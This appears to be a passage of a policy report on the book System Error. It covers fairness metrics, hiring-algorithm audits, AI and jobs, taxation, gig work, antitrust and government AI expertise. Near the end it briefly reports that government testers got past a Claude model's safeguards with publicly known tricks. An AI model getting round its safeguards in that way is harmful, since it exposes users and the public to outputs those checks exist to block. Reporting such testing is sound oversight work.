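A harmless member of Group A is four times as likely to receive a false warning as a harmless member of Group B, though the tool is equally accurate for both by the two measures it started with. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general relation in 2017. If *c* is the share of reoffenders caught, *v* the share of warnings that are correct and *r* the share of the group who reoffend, then:

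share wrongly flagged = *c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *r*/(1 − *r*)

With *c* and *v* both at 80%, the first two terms multiply to 0.2. The last term is 1 for Group A and 0.25 for Group B, which gives 20% and 5%. As long as *r* differs between the groups, a designer who equalizes two of the measures cannot equalize the third, unless the tool never gives a false warning or catches nobody.

If a better tool cut Group A's false warning rate to 5% and still caught 40 reoffenders, it would wrongly flag 2.5 people on average. About 94% of its warnings in Group A would then be correct, compared with 80% in Group B, so a judge would have to read the same warning differently depending on the defendant's group. More data does not remove this conflict. The data may also add to the problem, because courts usually count a new arrest as reoffending, and heavier policing of one group can therefore raise its *r*.

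An auditor has to know which measure of fairness to apply. The Washington Free Beacon's reviewer complains that the authors, faced with 21 definitions of fairness, conclude only that "we must pay attention to what fairness means in particular social contexts". That sentence is useless as guidance for a regulator, because a bank could not tell from it whether its lending model was legal, and an agency could not use it to prove a violation.

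The idea behind it is sound, though, and lawmakers have turned it into usable rules before. Since 1978, federal hiring guidelines have treated a group's selection rate as evidence of discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's. An employer who interviews 50% of male applicants should interview at least 40% of female ones, or be ready to show that the test measures something the job requires. For bail, a legislature might instead limit the share of harmless defendants whom a tool flags, because a wrongly jailed person can lose a job or a home. By the book's own argument, elected officials should make these value trade-offs, but a statute that says only "context" leaves them to the auditor.

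A clear standard also needs a government willing to enforce it. In April 2025 President Donald Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on unequal results rather than intent, the kind the four-fifths rule helps detect.

### How audit rules have fared

New York City was the first place in the country to require audits of hiring algorithms. Since July 2023, employers there who use an automated hiring tool have had to get an independent auditor to test it each year for differences by sex and race, publish a summary, and notify applicants. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can comply by publishing a bad result, though a rejected applicant could use the figures in a discrimination suit.

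Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research* found 18 reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgment or outweigh it, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies.

Enforcement depends heavily on complaints from applicants who may not know that a tool has judged them. The state comptroller's December 2025 audit found that the city had received only two complaints, Hoodline (2026) reports. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Brookings' *Why New York City is cracking down on AI in hiring* proposes an oversight board to vet the auditors and a national system for reporting discrimination. That would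 help with weak audits, but not with employers who never commission one.

Colorado went further with a 2024 law that never took effect. It would have required companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in hiring, lending, housing and other important decisions, and to assess their systems regularly. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026. The new version takes effect in January 2027. It drops the duty of care and the assessments, but keeps duties to tell people about the system, explain an unfavorable decision and offer human review. In System Error's terms, Colorado gave up most of its check on outcomes and kept transparency and due process.

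The EU's AI Act treats systems used in hiring, credit and policing as high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. Those duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Even then, the maker of a hiring tool will generally certify its own compliance rather than undergo the independent audit that Reich asked for, though European regulators can check afterward and impose fines.

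Leading AI companies have meanwhile voluntarily given outside evaluators access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR and three other organizations. It can remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication. These evaluators study dangerous capabilities and loss of control more than discrimination, and they see far more than a New York hiring auditor does.

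Within weeks, their independence proved limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated how fast the company's models were improving, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason may be good, but readers can't judge it, and no public official made the decision. New York's law, by contrast, compels publication but covers very little information. A statute could combine outside evaluation with compulsory publication by giving evaluators a legal right of access and letting a regulator, rather than the company, rule on redactions.

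### Jobs and retraining

When the book came out in 2021, AI's effect on workers was mostly a forecast. The evidence since then has so far mostly concerned young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from the payroll company ADP. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs.

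Broader measures showed much less effect. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was not changing unusually fast. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, using Danish records, found no measurable effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. In March 2026 two economists at Anthropic, an AI company with an interest in the answer, reported no clear rise in unemployment among workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, but tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people for those jobs.

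These findings are compatible because a company can stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off or having much effect on national unemployment. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology firms may explain part of the fall. All the figures predate the much more capable AI systems of late 2026, so later effects could be larger.

The authors propose broader opportunities for workers threatened by automation to learn new skills. In their summary of the book, they also ask whether a universal basic income might one day make the 40-hour week obsolete. Retraining is the more immediate proposal, and its record is mixed. A large randomized evaluation of federal job programs found that paying for training in addition to help from a counselor did not raise earnings within 30 months. Programs that screen applicants and train them for particular local employers have done better, raising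 earnings by at least a tenth in several trials, but they are small and selective. Retraining is also usually aimed at people who have lost a job, so it offers little to graduates who never got one. It also offers little to people who retrain for work that AI then takes over.

### Taxing wages and machines

Reich's other proposal, which he described to Stanford HAI, is that policymakers could change tax incentives to favor employing people over buying machinery that replaces them. A reader's review on Goodreads suggests that the book also quotes Bill Gates's well-known comparison between workers and robots. A factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays tax on that income, so Gates argued that a robot doing the same work should bear a similar tax. He wanted the money to fund retraining and did not mind if the tax slowed automation (Morris, 2017).

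In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated the effective tax rate on American labor at 25.5% to 33.5%, and the rate on equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. The government collects $12,750 on a $50,000 wage at the lower labor rate, but only about $2,500 on equipment that earns its owner $50,000. That difference of about $10,250 can make a machine the cheaper choice even when it does the job slightly worse than a person. These rates are averages, and a particular worker or machine may face quite different ones. They calculated that a better balance of taxes would raise employment by about 4%.

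Congress has moved mostly the other way. The tax law of July 2025 permanently lets companies deduct the full price of new equipment in the year they buy it. The share they could deduct at once had fallen to 40% and was due to reach zero in 2027. At the 21% corporate rate, a company that buys a $50,000 machine can now take $10,500 off its federal tax bill in the first year, instead of waiting years for part of the saving. The law also gives some workers a temporary income-tax deduction for tips and overtime, but it does not change payroll taxes, the main federal tax on hiring.

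Defenders of the full deduction are right that it treats machines and people alike on the company's own return, because companies deduct wages immediately too. Most of the remaining tax gap between them comes from payroll taxes and workers' income tax. ITIF's *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019) opposes any special levy, although it lists lost revenue, rising inequality, and the distortion from existing labor taxes as arguments for one. The distortion argument seems the strongest, because it holds even if automation never causes mass unemployment. Congress could reduce that distortion without a robot tax by cutting payroll taxes, perhaps first for young workers in entry-level jobs. This would avoid having officials decide whether software such as a spreadsheet counts as a robot, but Congress would need other revenue for Social Security, which payroll taxes fund.

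### Gig work

Software can also change jobs without eliminating them. Uber's app assigns and prices a driver's work, yet the company treats the driver as an independent contractor, with no right to the minimum wage, overtime or unemployment insurance. California's AB5, which Lorena Gonzalez wrote and the authors admire, took effect in 2020 and presumed that workers were employees. To classify someone as a contractor, a company had to show that the person worked free of its control, did work outside its usual business, and had an independent trade. Sachs and Block supported the bill in *Will California Legislate Fairness for Gig Workers* because of the protections drivers would gain.

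The test caught many people who were content with their status, such as freelance writers, whose work is part of a magazine's usual business. Reason, a libertarian magazine, notes that legislators eventually exempted about 100 industries, and takes this as a sign of a bad law. A 2024 study from the Mercatus Center, which generally favors free markets, found that self-employment fell by about 10% in the affected occupations, with no sign that regular jobs made up for the loss. This evidence is a stronger argument against AB5's breadth than against applying it to Uber, whose control over prices and assignments makes it hard to see its drivers as running independent businesses.

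Proposition 22, a 2020 California ballot measure, gave app-based drivers a smaller package of benefits instead of employee status. Drivers receive at least 120% of the minimum wage for time spent on a trip or delivery, but not for time spent waiting, and some get help with health insurance. Only one of the five companies that paid for the campaign was profitable, according to SCOCAblog's *Constitutional or not, Proposition 22 is bad for California*, and Uber had lost $14.2 billion in three years. The state's Supreme Court upheld the measure in July 2024.

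The measure fits poorly with the authors' view of democracy, in which the losing side can reopen a question later. The legislature can amend it only with a seven-eighths majority, so in practice a future majority would need another expensive ballot campaign to change it. Legislators still had some room to act without one, and in October 2025 California gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionize and bargain collectively while they remain contractors.

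## Market power, corporate governance and government expertise

Uber, Lyft and three other companies spent about $200 million to win Proposition 22. Reich and his coauthors want to limit the power that comes with such wealth, but they make only modest use of antitrust law. This is the law against monopoly and anticompetitive conduct, and its strongest remedy is to break up a company. Reich told Stanford HAI that antitrust actions could help check Big Tech's concentrated power. According to a review on InApps, the book's last chapter adds that the threat of enforcement alone can change how companies behave.

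Sahami opposes break-ups. He told an audience at the Computer History Museum that splitting Facebook would make misinformation worse, because the smaller companies would be less equipped to deal with it. He expected government scrutiny to increase competition without a break-up, as he thought it had when Microsoft faced an antitrust suit.

Microsoft did change, but it took a lawsuit and years of court supervision as well as scrutiny. In 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states accused it of using its Windows monopoly to crush Netscape, a rival web browser. A judge ruled against the company in 2000 and ordered it split in two. An appeals court threw out the split a year later but upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. Microsoft then agreed to share the technical information rivals needed to work with Windows, and a court supervised it until 2011. The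 case supports Sahami's claim that competition can return without a break-up. It also suggests that a threat works best when a company has reason to think a court will carry it out.

### The case for breaking companies up

Other reformers put antitrust first. Since the late 1970s, American courts have judged monopolies mainly by whether they harm consumers, usually through higher prices. Rose notes in his review that this test is little help against companies that give their services away while buying or squashing competitors.

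Lina Khan made the best-known version of this criticism in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), which she wrote as a law student, four years before she became chair of the Federal Trade Commission. She argued that investors let Amazon forgo profits for years to grow, so low prices could be a way of gaining dominance. Amazon also runs the marketplace that competing sellers depend on, and it can use their sales data against them. Khan proposed either restoring stricter antitrust rules or regulating dominant platforms somewhat like railways, with a duty to treat all customers fairly.

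In *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), the legal scholar Tim Wu argues that concentrated industries buy political influence, and that the economic misery they cause can feed extremism, as he thinks it did in Germany before the Second World War. He wants the government to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

Senator Elizabeth Warren turned these ideas into a plan during her presidential campaign in 2019. Under the plan, a company with at least $25 billion in annual revenue could run an online marketplace or sell on it, but not both. Amazon would have to give up either its own product lines or its marketplace, and Google would have to separate its advertising exchange from the businesses that trade on it. Her regulators would also reverse mergers, including the two that Wu objects to.

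Warren has a good answer to Sahami. Her plan would create three companies, each with more than a billion users and enough money to pay moderators, rather than scatter Facebook's users among dozens of struggling start-ups. Her plan also fits Reich's complaint about Facebook's scale and lack of competitors better than Sahami's position does.

Her answer is less convincing about how those three companies would behave. An independent Instagram would still sell advertisements and compete for attention. Ormerod, in *Disciplining Mechanisms*, warns that competitive pressure can push companies to exploit more data. Meta responded to TikTok's rise by filling its feeds with recommended videos, and by August 2026 it was telling an appeals court that friends' posts made up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*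 (2026). Competition took Facebook further from its stated purpose of connecting people. A break-up would reduce Zuckerberg's power but might not improve the feeds.

### Google and Meta in court

The government has won two monopoly cases against Google but has not obtained a break-up in either. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. Those payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021. The Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he refused in September 2025. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but let it keep paying for default placement, partly because a ban could hurt the companies that receive the money. He also thought AI chatbots had begun to give Google real competition.

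Both sides appealed. State officials argue that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google replies that "competition on the merits" is never illegal (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Google and the Justice Department asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

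The other case concerned the technology that sells advertising space on other companies' websites. In 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had an illegal monopoly there, but in September 2026 she called a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed". According to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*, she ordered Google to make its tools work with competitors' products, give publishers more data about its auctions and appoint an internal monitor. She feared that AI would transform the industry before a long break-up was complete. Reason's *Judge rejects Trump administration's plan to break up Google's ad business* (2026) welcomed the outcome, arguing that punishing a company for building the best product does not help the businesses or users whom antitrust is supposed to protect. But Brinkema had ruled against Google for illegally protecting its monopoly, which a company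 can do even if its product is excellent.

The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled entirely in Meta's favor, finding that it was not currently a monopoly because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the commission was still asking an appeals court to revive the case in October 2026.

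These results fit Sahami's preference for milder remedies but not his confidence in scrutiny. Google kept paying for defaults through years of litigation. In the year after Mehta's decision, the share price of Google's parent company rose 45%, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026), though enthusiasm for AI explains some of the rise. Warren could reply that her plan avoids the problem because Congress would set the rule by company size, so nobody would need to prove a monopoly. Similar bills cleared a House committee in 2021 but went no further.

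The Meta case is a better argument for Weinstein's proposal to police mergers when they happen. The commission let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. When it later tried to undo the purchases, it had to prove a monopoly in a market that TikTok had changed.

### Data portability

As an alternative to a break-up, the authors propose data portability, a user's right to move their data to a competing service. If leaving is easy, a company has to treat its users better to keep them.

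Since 2003, Americans have been able to keep their phone numbers when they switch carriers, which is an encouraging precedent for data portability. But a phone customer who switches can still call everyone they know, whereas someone who moves ten years of photographs to a new social network finds none of their friends there. Europeans have had a legal right to data portability since 2018, and it has not produced a serious challenger to Facebook.

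Weinstein therefore also asked for interoperability in his Denizen interview, meaning that competing services would have to work together. A user could then leave WhatsApp and still message people who stayed. The EU's Digital Markets Act now requires this of the largest messaging services, and in November 2025 Meta announced that WhatsApp users in Europe could chat with users of two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. This is a start, but its effect is limited because few people have friends on either app.

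Portability can also conflict with privacy, because much of a social network's value comes from information about other people. Before 2015, Facebook let users share their friends' data with outside apps. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz, which let its maker obtain data on as many as 87 million people. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica then used that data. A safe rule would let users take their own posts and keep contact with willing friends, without giving those friends' profiles to a new company.

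Even that would not give a newcomer the data that a dominant company has collected from billions of users. *Regulating the Feedback Effect* proposes making market leaders share data with competitors, on the grounds that ordinary antitrust remedies do not address such concentration. Mehta's order requires something similar of Google. Neeva, the search engine that struggled to become a default option, closed to the public in 2023, two years before the order.

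### Who controls the company

Competition limits a company from outside. The authors also want to change who makes decisions inside it, though this is one of their vaguer proposals. Many technology founders hold special shares with ten votes each, while the public buys shares with one. If a founder owns a fraction *x* of the company, all in special shares, and nobody else has any, the founder's share of the votes is:

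10*x* / (10*x* + 1 − *x*)

This exceeds one half when *x* is greater than 1/11, so a founder who owns just over 9% of a company can outvote everyone else. Zuckerberg controls Meta this way, with about 13% of the shares and roughly 60% of the votes.

Reich told Denizen that he would welcome experiments with other kinds of company, such as benefit corporations, whose directors must consider the public as well as shareholders. He did not want to wait for them, since the book does not treat capitalism itself as the problem. He was skeptical of Signal's nonprofit ownership as a general model because it relies on people who have made a fortune in ordinary business. Signal's early funding came largely from a founder of WhatsApp, who had sold that company to Facebook.

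OpenAI later became the most prominent experiment with outside control, which proved weak. A nonprofit board with a duty to humanity governed the company. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. In 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a benefit corporation in which the nonprofit owns about a quarter of the shares but still appoints the board. Under the law of Delaware, where most such companies register, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public benefit, so the legal duty to the public is weak because the public cannot enforce it.

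Weinstein also expected pressure from employees, because companies were competing for talented young engineers who cared about these issues. That was reasonable in 2021, but young engineers have less leverage now that employers hire fewer of them. In 2024, Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests over a contract with the Israeli government.

### Why regulation lags

Weinstein sees today's dispute as part of a "race between disruption and democracy" that began with the telegraph. At the Computer History Museum, he described a cycle in which private companies innovate and one comes to dominate because the infrastructure is expensive to build. That company uses its wealth to influence politicians. Government eventually regulates it, but the rules stay the same while the technology changes, until public anger gives politicians another chance to act.

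The telephone followed this pattern closely. AT&T came to dominate the American network in the early twentieth century. Congress created the Federal Communications Commission to regulate it in 1934, and for decades the government tolerated the monopoly. An antitrust suit broke up the company in 1984, and long-distance prices fell as competitors grew. Wu uses this history to argue for break-ups, so it does not support the authors' milder approach. In 1996 Congress rewrote the old telephone rules to encourage competition, but the same act contained Section 230, which laid the ground for the next cycle.

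To shorten the delay, Weinstein wants government to test technologies while they are still small in scale. He told Nonprofit Quarterly that state and local governments could run these tests before harmful effects reach everyone. His model is the self-driving car, which companies must test under permits before offering it widely.

California has shown how this can work. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car knocked her into its path. The state suspended Cruise's permit within weeks, while its competitor Waymo kept operating. Weinstein's example of people asleep in the back seat is less apt, because it sounds like the misuse of driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which customers could buy without any such trial. Social media would be harder to test, because an app does not stay in one city and its effects on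 politics may appear only after most people have joined.

### Expertise without lobbyists

Both trials and the orders against Google need officials who can understand the results. The Justice Department warned Brinkema that the company could manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect", and Google is already disputing how officials want to carry out Mehta's remedies, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

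In 2018 Senator Orrin Hatch asked Zuckerberg how Facebook made money if its users did not pay. Weinstein recalled that everyone laughed nervously. He blames Congress and successive presidents for cutting back the government's own expertise, which left politicians to learn about technology from companies' lobbyists. He told the College Board that the book's eighth chapter proposes changes to the civil service, the staffing of elected officials' offices and scientific advice in the executive branch.

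The most specific proposal, which this report takes from Farrell and Weyl's review, is to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The office wrote about 750 reports for Congress from 1972 to 1995. Its board had six members from each chamber, divided equally between the parties. It usually set out the likely results of several policies and left the choice to legislators, which is very close to the view in System Error that experts should explain and citizens' representatives should choose. The office cost little more than $20 million a year when a new Republican majority ended its funding. Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could revive the office by voting to fund it. An attempt in 2019 failed, partly because Congress's audit office had set up its own technology team.

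Weinstein also wants more technologists in government, working for the public interest. Events in 2025 showed why the public-interest condition matters. President Trump turned the US Digital Service, which had recruited engineers to improve public services, into the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) under Elon Musk. Its young engineers gained access to sensitive databases and helped cut agencies and staff. They had both the technical skill the authors thought government lacked and the optimization mindset the authors had criticized in Silicon Valley.

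### The AI Safety Institute

By then, Reich had taken part in a different attempt to build public expertise, as a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in late 2023 inside the government's standards agency. The institute could not compel companies, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before release. That autumn, the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers found that publicly known tricks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

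This improved on relying on lobbyists because government scientists could examine a model themselves. But it depended on an executive order and the companies' consent, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that national security had long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept its role in voluntary testing but put more emphasis on American competitiveness and on foreign models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

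Voters had chosen a president with different priorities, and under Reich's account of democracy, that president had the right to redirect an agency. A firmer legal basis might have protected the institute from a quick change of mission, but Congress closed the OTA even though it had its own statute, so public expertise needs the support of both parties to last.

### Winning agreement

In their review, Farrell and Weyl call the reforms "uniformly thoughtful" but say that the book has no theory of how a divided country would adopt them. *System Error* opens with the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, then concentrates on technology policy and better-informed legislators. The authors hope that voters will remove politicians who fail them, but the reviewers say this hope is "sketched out in light pencil". They argue that reformers need a coalition, which needs an opponent.

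*System Error* uses Taiwan as an example. In March 2014, students occupied the national legislature for 24 days to stop a trade deal with China. Half a million people rallied in support, and the government backed down. Audrey Tang, a programmer who had helped the protesters communicate, later became digital minister. Taiwan began using Pol.is, a program in which people write short statements and vote on those written by others. Nobody can reply directly, which discourages trolling, and the software identifies statements that win support from groups that otherwise disagree. Taiwanese officials used it to help settle rules for Uber.

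*System Error* also praises Tang, but Farrell and Weyl make a strong point against the book by emphasizing that the protest came before the software. Taiwan is a less certain model for what comes after a protest. The reviewers acknowledge that the platforms have covered few issues and do not bind legislators. Taiwanese politics has also remained bitter. In 2025 campaigners forced recall votes against 31 opposition legislators, all of which failed.

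Rose complains that the remedies are too general. This is fair for corporate governance, where *System Error* mostly endorses experiments, but reviving the OTA is a specific proposal that requires only funding.

The authors partly explain how reform could happen. Weinstein wants government to start with the most obvious harms, and Sahami told the College Board that "low-hanging fruit" such as privacy and retraining could win support from both parties. Early successes would show that democracy can handle harder questions.

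This theory had one clear success in federal policy in 2025. In May, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which the House had passed by 409 votes to 2. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. But the act did not lead to agreement on the harms Weinstein had named. Congress passed no general privacy law that year, and when Trump revoked Biden's order, he also ended its instructions to agencies on algorithmic discrimination. There was some common ground only on workers, since the administration's July 2025 AI plan called for retraining and for research into AI's effect on jobs.

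The race in that plan's title, *Winning the Race*, was with China. Farrell and Weyl had hoped that competition with China might unite Americans behind digital democracy. The administration instead used that competition as a reason to regulate less. Weinstein had rejected this argument in 2021 as a way to dodge responsibility.

Their advice about coalitions has held up better. In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, which would have ended many of the local experiments that Weinstein favors. Republican governors, child-safety groups and Democrats together opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to override many of them.
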